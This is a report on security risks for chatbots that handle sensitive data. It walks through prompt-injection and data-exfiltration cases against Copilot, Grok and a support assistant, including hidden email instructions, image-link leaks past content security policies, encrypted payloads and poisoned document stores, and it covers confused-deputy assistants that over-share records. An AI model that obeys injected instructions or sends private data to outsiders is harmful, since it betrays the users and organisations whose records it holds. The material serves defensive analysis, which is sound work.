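# Security threats and reference architectures for enterprise and government chatbots that handle sensitive data

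## How a chatbot that handles sensitive data is built

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, one word fragment at a time. Companies and public bodies build chatbots on LLMs so that people can ask for things in ordinary language, and they increasingly connect those chatbots to personal records, internal documents and business systems. That connection creates the security problem. A chatbot needs a person's pension record to explain their pension, for example, but any text that goes into the model can come out in an answer, possibly to someone who has no right to see it.

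Security specialists disagree about which safeguard to rely on most. Some favour detecting attacks, others favour limiting what a manipulated chatbot can reach, and others favour controlling the machines that process the data. Much of the official advice comes as reference architectures, which are reusable designs that name a system's components, the connections between them and the safeguards at each point. Some of these designs are quite general. The Singapore Government's *Abstract Architecture for LLM Application*, for example, warns that it is "a conceptual diagram and not a blueprint".

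Three older terms from information security, confidentiality, integrity and availability, describe what can go wrong. The U.S. Government Publishing Office's *§3542. Definitions* (2011), a section of US law, defines confidentiality as "preserving authorized restrictions on access and disclosure" and integrity as guarding against the improper modification or destruction of information. Availability means that people can access the information and the system when they need to. The US standard FIPS 199, as reproduced in InterPARES Trust's *NIST FIPS 199 2004*, treats any disruption of access or use as a loss of availability. A chatbot fails on confidentiality if it shows one person another's medical history, on integrity if it overwrites a bank account number, and on availability if it crashes on payment day.

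### One question, step by step

A hypothetical benefits agency has an assistant on its website that answers claimants' questions. The assistant retrieves policy documents and case files, and it can send email. A claimant asks it why her housing payment fell last month.

The agency is invented, but GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, has many of the components the agency needs. *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), from the Government Digital Service (GDS), announced the chatbot's launch in the GOV.UK app on 14 May 2026. GDS has also described how it built the chatbot and what happens to users' data.

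The claimant first logs in through a service that checks her identity and passes an identifier to the chatbot's software. The login record is already sensitive, because it shows that a named person claims benefits, and the login service's administrators could read it. GOV.UK Chat users sign in through One Login, the government's account system. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* privacy notice of October 2025, written for the test on iPhones, describes a code that groups each person's questions into a conversation history and tracks their use of the service. The identifier matters more at the benefits agency, because every later check on whose file the assistant may open depends on it.

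Her question then reaches the application server, the ordinary software that connects the user, the data and the model. People type more than they need to, so she may mention her rent, her illness or her ex-husband's new job, and the agency's developers and system administrators could read all of it. GDS runs filters that remove personal data from questions, but it warns users that its system will process whatever the filters miss. *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) explains that the service uses a person's previous messages as context for new questions, so a detail from an earlier exchange may be sent with an unrelated question.

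The Government Digital Service (GDS) also checks questions before the model answers them. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (GDS, 2026) describes a guardrail that blocks inappropriate questions. A guardrail is a filter or classifier that checks what enters or leaves the model and can block or flag it. The system also has a router that sorts messages into categories such as greetings, requests for advice, and questions that GOV.UK content can answer. The router is itself a language model that selects from a fixed list of strategies, so some of the handling at this early stage depends on a model's output rather than a programmed rule.

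Next, the server assembles the model's input, starting with the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. GDS uses its system prompt to tell the model to base answers only on GOV.UK guidance. The benefits agency's might add that the assistant should discuss only the logged-in claimant's case. The system prompt is a poor place to keep a password or the thresholds for a fraud check, because the developers who maintain it can read it, and so can users if the model repeats it in an answer.

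Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means looking up relevant documents and adding them to the model's input before it answers. Before anyone asks a question, software splits each document into passages, and a second model, called an embedding model, converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, the software converts it the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, and copies their text into the input. GDS splits pages at their headings, uses Amazon's Titan embedding model, and re-ranks the results to put more current and relevant pages first.

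Sensitive records enter in bulk at this step. GOV.UK Chat largely avoids this problem because GDS filters out pages likely to contain personal data before they reach the searchable database. The benefits agency cannot exclude personal data, because the claimant is asking about her own file, which holds her income, household, bank details and perhaps a doctor's letter. Database administrators could read the file, and so could any user whose question makes the software fetch it, unless permissions are checked first. A cautious design would search only policy documents by meaning and fetch the case file using the identifier from the login.

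The server now sends the instructions, conversation, policy passages and case file to the model together. No earlier point in the system holds so much at once. Who could read this data depends on who runs the model. Many organisations use an inference provider, a company that runs a model and processes customers' prompts on its own machines. GOV.UK Chat runs Anthropic's Claude models on Amazon Web Services, in accounts that the Government Digital Service (GDS) controls. GDS states that Anthropic neither stores the data nor has access to it, but Amazon remains a possible reader because it runs the machines.

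To answer, the model may need a tool, which is a function the chatbot can call, such as one that queries a database or sends an email. The model outputs a request in a set format with the function's name and inputs, and the application server either runs the function or refuses the request. For the claimant, one request might fetch her payment history and another might email her a copy of the decision letter. Both contain personal data that the operator of the receiving system could read, and whoever owns the email address could read the letter. A web search can also disclose data. The US General Services Administration (GSA) offers federal staff an assistant called USAi, and GSA's *USAi Trial Privacy Policy* lists search queries that the chat generates from users' prompts. Such a query could carry part of a confidential prompt to an outside search service.

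The response passes back through the server to the claimant's screen, and it can contain anything that was in the input. GDS uses a second guardrail to validate answers before users get them. Once an answer is delivered, the operator no longer controls it, and anyone who shares the claimant's phone could read it. GDS suggests that people on shared devices clear their conversation history.

GDS keeps conversations on its server for 12 months, even if the user clears the history, and then deletes them. It uses Google's services for analytics and keeps that data for the same period. Experts also analyze the conversation logs, which GDS describes as central to improving the chatbot. On USAi, each agency's administrators can open their own agency's logs for a limited time. GSA says the model vendors have no access to prompts, responses or uploaded documents.

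In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output as well as its tool use. Attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls can reveal them early. But such a log is a second copy of everything sensitive in the system, and often a different group of staff can open it. The benefits agency would have to protect its logs about as carefully as its case files.

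### Instructions and data in one stream

The server joins the system prompt, the conversation, the retrieved passages and any tool results into a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, and the model computes what is likely to come next. Markers show where each part begins, but they are also tokens in the sequence. The model has no built-in division between orders and material to work on, though operators tend to think of the system prompt and the case file that way.

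Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for, say, a surname, and the database runs them. Programmers solved it with parameterised queries, which send the command and the surname separately so that the database engine can never interpret the surname as a command. David C argues that nothing equivalent exists for language models, because internally there is "only ever 'next token'".

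Developers can train a model to prioritize the operator's text, and they can label all other text. GDS passes each retrieved passage to the model as a structured object with its page description and headings, which helps keep input consistent. These measures make the model more likely to follow the operator's instructions but cannot guarantee this, because the labels and structure reach the model as more text. The model therefore remains vulnerable to prompt injection, which is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the operator's.

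### Access rights on documents and on training data

Until retrieval copies a document into the model's input, the document is a separate object with its own access control list, which records who may open it. Ordinary software can compare that list with the user's login identity and leave out any document the user may not open. Security engineers call this check a deterministic control, meaning that software rules enforce it and the result does not depend on a model's judgement. If the claimant has no right to a file, the check keeps its text from reaching the model, so no phrasing of her question can extract it.

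Some organisations fine-tune a model, which means continuing its training on their own documents so that it learns their subject matter. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's numerical weights, and afterwards no identifiable part of the model corresponds to a particular document, so an access list has nothing to attach to. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that fine-tunes a model on personnel data, including pay policies, and then lets an employee outside the personnel department use it. The employee may extract the policies on purpose or come across them by accident, and the model can reveal them by paraphrasing as well as by quoting.

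The same Microsoft researchers propose a strict rule that a person may use a fine-tuned model only if they have the right to open every document in its training set. If each person is linked to the documents they may open, a permissible model corresponds to a group of people and a group of documents in which every person is linked to every document. Mathematicians call this a biclique. Under this rule, a model for the whole company can train only on what the whole company may read, and each more restricted document shrinks the set of permitted users. Finding the biclique with the most links is computationally hard (NP-complete), so the researchers use a shortcut. They start from each access list already in use, collect all the documents it covers, and add anyone else who may read all of them. Microsoft offers a version of this in its Copilot Tuning product.

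Under this rule, no claimant at the benefits agency may use a model trained on even two claimants' files, because no claimant has the right to read another's file. The agency's assistant can therefore receive case files only through retrieval.

Checking access at retrieval has weaknesses. When an assistant drafts an email reply, the user may be entitled to see a document that the recipient is not. Bhatt and colleagues therefore want the software to check the rights of everyone in the exchange. If a recipient lacks access, the software should ask for the user's explicit consent when the user reviews each draft, and should leave the document out when the assistant sends mail on its own. They call this protection provable, but the proof assumes that the access lists are correct, and they acknowledge that the lists can be wrong. *Permit* (2026) adds that retrieval errors and misclassified documents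 can still cause leaks, and that a model can sometimes infer a restricted fact by combining permitted ones. Even so, an administrator can find and correct a wrong access list, but has no comparable way to remove one document from a trained model.

### Three kinds of deployment

Chatbots that handle sensitive data differ mostly in who uses them and what they can access. A public chatbot is open to anyone, including attackers, and usually draws on published material. The US government's America.gov, launched on 29 September 2026, is a large example. Kelly (2026), in *Google is a technology partner for the launch of America.gov*, says it is meant to help 100 million people and confirms that it uses Google's Gemini model. According to Oberoi (2026), in *The US government now has an AI chatbot*, it draws on more than 29,000 official sources and does not ask for an account or a name.

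In a public service, much of the sensitive material comes from users. This chatbot lets people upload the PDF letters that agencies send them and ask questions about the contents. A letter about somebody's retirement benefits is personal data even if the service never asked for a name.

An internal staff assistant has fewer users, all of them identified, and more sensitive documents. Examples are USAi and GovAI Chat, which the Australian government built for its public servants and scheduled for an alpha trial in April 2026 and a beta in July. Staff access GovAI Chat through a system that verifies their identity, they can upload files, and their activity is subject to the government's standard audit logging. The alpha version did not handle information at the "Protected" security level, which the developers deferred to later releases. A login keeps out most outsiders, but it does not stop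 the assistant from giving staff information they aren't authorized to see. An answer that is fine for a personnel manager may be a breach if a colleague receives it.

An assistant that can act in other systems carries a further risk, because a mistake can change something in those systems as well as reveal data. Ukraine's Diia.AI started on the government's web portal, where it issues income certificates on request. The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026) announced on 14 May 2026 that the assistant had moved into the mobile app, where it also issues residency certificates for adults and children and notifies people of traffic fines. The notification includes a payment link, so the citizen still decides whether to pay. Bhatt and colleagues make the same distinction for email, where a person must approve a message that the assistant only drafts but has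 no chance to check one that it sends itself.

Diia.AI is also split in a way designed to keep records away from a cloud model. Fedorov's *Diia.AI*, written as the responsible minister, describes a hybrid system that runs partly on machines inside Diia's own secure perimeter and partly on Google's cloud, with state registry data shielded from the cloud model. Komersant's *The Ministry of Digital Transformation has explained how to obtain certificates* relays the ministry's assurance that software turns names and confidential details into encrypted codes before anything reaches the model. These are an operator's statements about its own product. The design is plausible for registry data, where names and tax numbers sit in labelled fields. It is harder to see how the software could catch every confidential detail in a citizen's free-text message, where nothing marks those details.

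A chatbot can move from one of these categories to another. The operators of America.gov plan to add forms, applications and renewals in 2027, which would turn it from an information service into one that takes actions.

### The benefits agency's threat model

The benefits agency's assistant combines the difficult features of all these systems. Any claimant can use it, it draws on restricted records, and it can send email. Before choosing safeguards, its designers need a threat model, which describes what is worth protecting, who might attack it and where an attack could get in. NIST, the US standards institute, classes threat modeling in its *threat modeling* glossary entry as a kind of risk assessment that covers both how somebody might attack a system or data and how its owner defends it.

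The case files are the most obvious asset. The logs are nearly as valuable because they collect extracts from many files in one place. Most of the policy documents are public, but internal guidance on detecting fraud is not. The application server holds credentials for the case-file database, and if those credentials open every file, a single error in the server's checks exposes every claimant. The agency's email address is also an asset because claimants trust messages sent from it. People also depend on correct records and a working service when a payment goes missing.

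Some of the likeliest attackers have little technical skill. A claimant might try to read someone else's file, and an abuser looking for a former partner's new address has a strong motive to do so. A thief might use a stolen login. Employees of the agency or its hosting companies might misuse their access. Outsiders without an account can also get text to the assistant by sending a letter or email that ends up in a case file.

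A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parties or components trusted to different degrees. The agency's system has at least seven.

| Trust boundary | What crosses it | Why trust changes there |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant to application server | Questions, uploaded files | Anyone with a login can type or upload anything |
| Outside correspondents to case file | Letters and emails from landlords, employers, doctors | The agency stores text that it did not write |
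| Document stores to model input | Policy passages, case-file extracts | Restricted records join text from less trusted people |
| Application server to inference provider | The complete input and the answer | Another company's machines process it |
| Model to tools | Requests to query records or send email | The request may reflect any text in the input |
| Email tool to recipient | Messages and attachments | The agency cannot call the information back |
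| Live system to logs | Copies of inputs, answers and tool calls | Different staff can open them |

Conventional security covers the first of these boundaries fairly well, because the claimant has to log in and the agency knows who she is. Her landlord never logs in, but if he writes to the agency about her rent, his letter goes into her case file. The next time she asks about her housing payment, the server may copy his words into the model's input next to the agency's instructions.

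## How prompt injection makes a chatbot reveal data

Suppose the claimant has moved house, and her former landlord wants to know where she went. He ends his letter to the benefits agency with a paragraph telling the agency's assistant to look up her new address and email it to him. The model may treat that paragraph as an instruction when it processes the letter.

The term "prompt injection" dates from May 2022, when a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, used it in asking whether services built on OpenAI's GPT-3 model were open to an equivalent of SQL injection. Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble reported the weakness to OpenAI the same month as "command injection". The term "prompt injection" caught on in September, after a programmer, Simon Willison, began using it independently. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in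 which users talk a model into saying something its maker forbids, and complains that developers who confuse the two dismiss prompt injection as someone else's problem.

### Attacks by users, by outsiders and over several turns

In direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions into the chat. A claimant who tries this on the benefits agency's assistant can mostly reach her own file, which she is already allowed to read. She gains more by extracting material the assistant uses for everyone, such as the internal guidance on detecting fraud, or other people's files if the server doesn't check which ones she is allowed to open.

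El Yadini (2026), in *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please*, describes a direct attack that the security company Quarkslab carried out for a client on the pre-production version of a customer-support assistant. The system prompt contained a guardrail, and the assistant refused every direct question about itself. The testers' first 129 attempts all asked for such information, and all failed. The testers then demanded output in raw JSON, a format programs use to exchange data, and attempt 131 produced the first leak. Over the rest of the exercise, the assistant's replies contained its tool calls with their inputs, the output of its safety classifier, and internal procedures written for support staff, but never the system prompt.

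The guardrail in the system prompt failed because it covered questions but not the form of the answer, and nothing checked the answer afterwards. To protect the client, El Yadini demonstrates the flaw on a replica, a support assistant for an invented health insurer, whose server passes on whatever the model generates. Quarkslab does not know which model the client used, so the replica runs on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. It therefore shows how the leak works but not how often the attack would succeed on the real system. El Yadini concludes that filtering the output is the only reliable fix. That seems right for the tool calls and classifier results, which the server needs but the customer does not. An access check at retrieval would have protected the staff procedures earlier, before they reached the model.

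In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in content that the chatbot reads, such as an email, document or web page. The instructions enter the chatbot's input when someone else asks a question that brings in that content. The attacker doesn't need access to the chatbot, so requiring users to log in doesn't prevent the attack. The person asking the question usually sees nothing odd, because the instructions can be in parts of a page or message that only software reads.

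An attacker can also spread the work over several turns, so that no single message looks much like an attack. In *CoSnitch* (2026), researchers at Varonis, a data security company, asked Microsoft's consumer chatbot, Copilot Personal, how to make it run a prompt without the user pressing Enter. Copilot replied that this was impossible and gave a technical reason. The researchers based each new question on the reason Copilot had just given. After several exchanges, one of the refusals described an undocumented setting in Copilot's web address, along with the protections that were supposed to disable it. The researchers built a link with that setting, and it worked. Each message would have looked like a reasonable technical question to a guardrail that examined it separately.

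Some chatbots keep a memory of their users, so an injected instruction can take effect days or months later. In February 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that instructions hidden in a document could enter the long-term memory of Google's Gemini and take effect when the user typed something later. Google rated the risk as low, partly because Gemini notifies users when its memory changes. Varonis found a similar flaw in Copilot Personal, where summarising a web page for a user could add an attacker's instructions to its memory. Few users check this memory, and the instructions remained through password changes and new devices until the user deleted them by hand.

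### The three conditions for data theft

According to Willison, an outsider whose instructions the model follows can obtain data only if the system combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". The benefits agency's assistant meets all three conditions because it reads case files, which contain letters from strangers, and can send email. Removing any one of the three would stop the landlord from getting the address, but the remaining damage and the drawbacks would depend on which one is removed.

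If the agency removed the assistant's access to private data, the assistant could read only published policy. The claimant might still upload the landlord's letter and ask what it means, and the model might follow the landlord's instruction to email him. But the email could contain only public guidance and whatever she had typed in that conversation, so her address would be safe unless she had mentioned it. The assistant could also no longer tell her why her payment fell, which is why the agency wanted the assistant.

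The agency could instead keep the case files but remove the untrusted content, by passing the model only payment records and staff decisions and no outside correspondence. The landlord's paragraph would then never reach the model directly. However, outside text can be hard to identify. If a caseworker pastes part of the letter into a file note, the landlord's words are now in a record that the agency regards as its own. The assistant would also be useless for questions about letters, which people often ask.

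Without a channel out, the model can still follow the instruction and find the claimant's address, but only the claimant sees it. The landlord can still do other harm, such as making the assistant tell her that she owes him money. This option therefore protects confidentiality but not integrity.

It is also easy to get wrong, because many things can serve as a channel. Willison counts any tool that can request a web address, and even a link that the user might click, as channels. The address can contain stolen text, which whoever runs the server can read in its records. Loading an image has the same effect, because the browser must request it from a server.

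Under a narrower rule that let the assistant email only the claimant, data could still leak, so the benefits agency would also have to restrict what the emails contain. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) explains that these emails could include images from outside websites, so a user who opened one sent a request to an attacker's server. That request could carry a working download link to the user's files.

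### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their email, files and Teams chats. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found that they could steal data from it by sending a single email. They called the flaw EchoLeak. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) adds a timeline and an analysis of the defences, based on public material rather than a reproduction of the attack.

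The attacker is outside the organisation and has no account or access to Copilot. They can only email an employee, who must occasionally use Copilot for ordinary work. The attack succeeds only if Copilot's search retrieves the email when the employee asks a question. To make this more likely, Aim Labs wrote a long email with sections on subjects that staff often ask about, such as leave of absence, and repeated the instructions in each section.

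Microsoft's first safeguard was a classifier that looks for injected instructions before they reach the model. The classifier let Aim Labs' email through because it was worded as a request to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI system. Ordinary business email is full of such requests. Ravia thinks an email like this is inherently difficult, though not impossible, to detect.

The instructions told the model to pick out the most sensitive information in its input and add it to a web address on the attacker's server. Copilot's software was supposed to remove links to outside sites from every answer. It recognised the usual way of writing a link in Markdown, a formatting notation many chatbots use, but missed a variant that puts the address on a separate line. The attacker's link therefore stayed in the answer, but the employee still had to click on it.

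An image removed the need for a click, because browsers fetch images as soon as they display an answer. Images and links have similar Markdown syntax, so the same gap let the image through.

Another safeguard, the content security policy, then blocked the image. This policy lists the sites from which a browser may load material, and Microsoft's list included a number of its own services but not the attacker's server. Aim Labs first found a route through SharePoint that required the employee to accept an invitation, and then a better one through Teams, which had a service that would fetch any web address. The browser contacted Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams passed the request containing the stolen data on to the attacker's server.

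The email also asked the recipient not to refer to it, for compliance reasons, so Copilot's answer did not list it as a source. At most, the employee would have noticed what looked like a broken image.

Researchers call an attack "zero-click" when the victim does not have to click on, open or approve anything. EchoLeak fits this definition, although the employee must at some point ask Copilot a question that makes it retrieve the email. This can be an ordinary question that the employee asks for their own reasons.

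The attacker could take anything in the model's input at that moment, including the chat history, the emails and files Copilot had retrieved, and details loaded in advance, such as the user's name. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers did not have to do anything, and published it on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft said no customers had been affected. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from outside content. They also mention reports of an option that restricts Copilot's use of external messages in some contexts. This would reduce its exposure to untrusted content, but users would lose some useful answers.

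Only the classifier relied on a model. The link filter and the content security policy were deterministic and worked as specified, but the filter's rules missed an unusual notation and the policy's rules allowed a Teams service that the attack could use. None of the three controls addressed the underlying design, in which a stranger's email entered the same input as the organisation's private documents and could direct what the model did with them. Ravia calls this an "LLM Scope Violation" and compares it to a program with few privileges using a more privileged one to reach data that it could not open itself.

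Ravia also describes EchoLeak as the first practical attack on an LLM application that adversaries could weaponise. Willison lists 14 similar earlier cases, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023, and notes that vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the channel through which data left. Ravia bases the claim on the narrower point that in earlier attacks, the user had to direct the chatbot to the malicious content or the attacker could obtain only limited data.

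### Copilot and Grok in 2026

Closing one channel leaves the others open. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), published in June, describes another attack on the enterprise version of Microsoft 365 Copilot. The attack used a link to a genuine Microsoft address, with the attacker's instructions in the part reserved for a search query. If an employee clicked the link, Copilot's search treated the instructions as the employee's own request and looked through their mailbox.

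Microsoft's safeguard turned any active content in the answer into harmless text, but only after Copilot had finished writing. By then the browser had displayed the unfinished answer and requested the image in it. The content security policy would have blocked a request to the attacker's server, but it allowed requests to Bing, whose image search would fetch an address supplied by anyone, as Teams had done in EchoLeak. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and patched it.

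The August finding, CoSnitch, began with the link that Varonis had built by questioning Copilot. It affected Copilot Personal, and United Nations University notes that the enterprise version, Microsoft 365 Copilot, was not vulnerable to this particular chain. A link to Copilot Personal can fill in a prompt, but the user is supposed to press Enter to run it. The undocumented setting bypassed that step, so one click ran the attacker's prompt. Copilot could then search any accounts the victim had connected, such as Gmail or Google Drive, and send the results out by fetching a web address that contained them. Nothing checked whether the user had asked for the search or whether the address contained private data. In one test, Varonis retrieved an email containing a password. Varonis reported the flaw in December 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 18 August 2026.

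Two days later the security company Adversa AI published *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026), which describes an attack on xAI's chatbot Grok that needs no click on a suspicious link. The user asks Grok to summarise a web page that contains a block of encrypted text, the key, and a request to decrypt it. Grok decrypts the block by running a short program, so the attacker's instructions appear as the output of its own code. Adversa AI argues that the model is more likely to follow instructions in such output than the same instructions on a web page.

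Following the decrypted instructions, Grok combined the user's name, rough location, subscription level and prompts from the conversation into a supposed decryption key, then opened a web address containing it. It did this without asking the user or showing a warning.

The input filters could not read the encrypted part because they classify text and do not run programs. Attackers have long used simple codes to get past filters, but a model can often decode those without running a program, and in principle a model used as a filter can too. Proper encryption requires running the decryption. The attack also succeeded because there was no effective check on outgoing requests. This failure matters more, since such a check could have stopped the theft however the instructions arrived. Adversa AI has an interest in this conclusion because it sells a product that monitors AI agents in this way,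 but its account of the attack supports the conclusion.

Adversa AI reported the flaw to xAI on 3 June and could still reproduce it on 19 August. The same technique made Google's Gemini produce material that it normally refuses to produce, including its system instructions. By August, the technique worked much less often on Gemini.

### Poisoning a document store

In the Grok attack, the user has to choose the attacker's page. An attacker who plants text in a document store only has to wait for the chatbot's own search to find it. Researchers call this poisoning the store. The planted text may contain instructions or just false information, such as the wrong bank account for repayments, which the model then repeats in its answers. The text stays in the store until someone removes it, and it can affect people who have no connection with the attacker.

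To succeed, the attacker needs the software to retrieve the text and the model to act on it. Retrieval depends on how close the numbers for a passage are to the numbers for a question. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two lists of numbers **a** and **b**, it is

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|),

where the top line multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and the bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two lists, treated as arrows in space. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way and falls as they diverge. One passage is close to only some questions, so an attacker does better with many passages that carry the same instructions but lie near different subjects. Ravia calls this "RAG spraying". The attacker can send many emails, or one long email that the software splits into passages.

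Aim Labs added random characters to a text, replaced some letters with similar-looking symbols, and compared the result with the original using OpenAI's embedding model text-embedding-ada-002. The similarity fell as low as 0.7, which was lower than the similarity between "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science", even though the researchers expected a language model to understand both versions of the text equally well. The test used one embedding model and measured only similarity, not successful thefts. Aim Labs did not know which embedding model Copilot used, so for EchoLeak it relied on the section headings instead. Copilot then retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but Ravia does not report how often.

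Models do not always follow instructions injected into retrieved text. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,200 controlled experiments in which 13 models received web pages in four forms. Compliance with the injected instructions peaked at 8%, in smaller models that received the page as plain text. Keeping the page's structure lowered compliance.

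Even an 8% success rate is a concern for text that stays in a store, because it can be retrieved many times. If each retrieval had an independent 8% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in ten retrievals would be 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%. The true figure could be much lower because real retrievals are not independent, and a passage that fails once will probably fail again. But a determined attacker can revise the text and try again.

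The benefits agency can limit the damage if it fetches each case file using the identifier from the login. The landlord's letter can then appear only in conversations about his former tenant. If the software instead searched all correspondence by meaning, one cleverly written letter could turn up in the answers to thousands of claimants. Fetching by identifier does not protect the tenant, but it removes most of the reward for a large-scale attack.

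### What is known of criminal use

EchoLeak, SearchLeak, CoSnitch and the Grok attack all came from security researchers, and a client had commissioned Quarkslab's test. Microsoft found no customers affected by EchoLeak, and Varonis has seen no evidence that anyone exploited CoSnitch. These demonstrations show that the attacks were possible on real products, but they provide little evidence of how often criminals attempt them.

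Surveys of the public web have found many injected instructions but few serious attempts to steal data. Google searched monthly archives of two to three billion pages each for typical injection phrases, used its Gemini model to judge the intent of the matches, and then reviewed the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were articles about prompt injection. The genuine cases included pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI summaries, and instructions meant to keep AI systems away. A small number were crude attempts to steal data. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025, but malicious cases increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

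Khodayari and colleagues examined 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, or roughly one affected page per 100,000 addresses. A few recurring templates accounted for most of the injections. About 70% were in parts of the page that browsers do not display.

The two surveys could not cover email, which was the route into Microsoft 365 Copilot, and there is now evidence that criminals use it. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports on a real campaign that the security company Barracuda analysed. The sample came from a public-sector domain and looked like internal correspondence. It carried a password-protected attachment for the human reader and hidden instructions that could make an AI assistant describe the email as legitimate or urgent in its summary. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign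 was.

That injection was meant to get a person to open the email. The data would then be stolen by an older method, through stolen login details or malicious software, so the campaign is weaker evidence of criminals extracting records through a chatbot than the headline might suggest. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools to attack AI agents, which would be closer to extracting records through a chatbot.

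Companies as well as criminals have tried prompt injection. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the Chinese cloud company used prompts to ask AI agents for local data and their operating instructions. The company described this as an anti-abuse measure and said in December that it would stop.

None of these reports describes a confirmed theft of an organisation's records through its chatbot, but such a theft could be hard to notice. In EchoLeak the victim would have seen a broken image, and in CoSnitch the outgoing request looked like any other request Copilot makes to fetch a page. An organisation that does not record what its chatbot reads and which addresses it contacts would probably have no way to detect the theft.

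## Leaks and misuse that need no prompt injection

Thieves have had more visible success with ordinary security failures than with prompt injection. In August 2025, thieves used access keys stolen from a sales chatbot to copy customer records out of other companies' systems. In spring 2026, others took over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support assistant for password resets. A filter for injected instructions would probably have missed both attacks, because the first group didn't need to talk to the chatbot and the second asked for something the assistant was built to do.

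### Assistants that ignore access rights

Suppose the benefits agency gives its caseworkers an assistant as well. A caseworker may open only the files assigned to her, and the case-file database enforces this when she logs in herself. But the assistant uses a service account, a login that belongs to a program rather than a person, and the developers gave that account access to everything so that the assistant would work for all staff. When she asks about her neighbour, the database checks the service account's rights rather than hers and returns the neighbour's file.

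Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority on behalf of somebody who lacks it. *Confused Deputies in Slack*, Beede's poster at the DEF CON 34 security conference in 2026, reports this fault in two working assistants that answered staff inside Slack, a workplace messaging service. One handled IT and security questions, and the other helped software developers. A red team (testers who act as attackers) spent a month on them and found that they carried out actions with over-privileged service accounts instead of the permissions of the person asking. The same fault in a search tool gives people documents they have no right to open.

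Beede also describes attacks that exploited Slack threads with several people in them. Even without an attacker, the assistant may answer one person's request in front of others who don't have the same access rights. Bhatt and colleagues proposed that software handling email should check the rights of everyone in the exchange, and that rule would make sense here too.

Two assistants are too few to show how common the fault is, but there is reason to expect it elsewhere, because a shared account is much less work to build than a system that passes each person's identity to every connected service. Even a careful system can apply outdated permissions. If the software copies documents and their access lists into a search database, and a manager then removes someone's access to the original, that person can still read the copy until the next update.

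The fault is also hard to spot afterwards. The database's log shows the service account opening the neighbour's file, just as it opens many others every day. Unless the assistant keeps its own record of who asked for what, an investigator can't connect the file to the caseworker.

Meta seems to have had an incident with the same outcome, though perhaps not the same cause. *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026) cites a March report by *The Information* that an in-house AI agent had exposed sensitive user data to unauthorised people.

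### Software and account flaws

Many McDonald's franchisees screen job applicants through a website called McHire, where applicants chat with "Olivia", a chatbot made by Paradox.ai. In July 2025 the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry described how they got into the system behind it. McHire required single sign-on for McDonald's, but a separate sign-in page for Paradox staff accepted "123456" as both username and password, according to the trade publication SecurityWeek. Signing in there made the researchers administrators of a test restaurant.

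The password alone should have exposed very little, since a test restaurant does not need real applicants. The larger failure was in an API, an interface through which programs request data, which gave access to every applicant's chats. It lacked an authorisation check to confirm that a given administrator was allowed to see a given applicant's record. Krebs on Security (2025), a security news site, puts the number of records exposed, rather than stolen, at 64 million, including names, email addresses and phone numbers.

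Paradox.ai acknowledged the findings but called the lapse isolated and said its other customers were unaffected. Krebs on Security questioned this, citing recent security breaches involving the company's employees in Vietnam.

Attackers stole company data using access granted to Drift, an AI chat agent from Salesloft that businesses connect to their sales records. The connection uses OAuth, a standard that lets one service access another without the account holder's password. Drift instead holds a token, a string of characters that gives access to whoever has it. Between 8 and 18 August 2025, a group that Google calls UNC6395 used stolen Drift tokens to enter companies' Salesforce accounts, which hold records about those companies' customers. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the intruders systematically exported large volumes of data, and told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew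 of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

The stolen data included support cases, customer accounts, user records and sales opportunities, according to ThaiCERT's *UNC6395 Targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth Token Theft Campaign* (2025). The thieves wanted keys to other systems, such as Amazon Web Services and the data platform Snowflake, so the damage could spread beyond Salesforce. They also targeted Drift's connections to other services. Decipher's *UNC6395 Expands Data Theft Campaign to Email OAuth Tokens* (2025) reports that Google advised all customers to treat the tokens for those connections as compromised.

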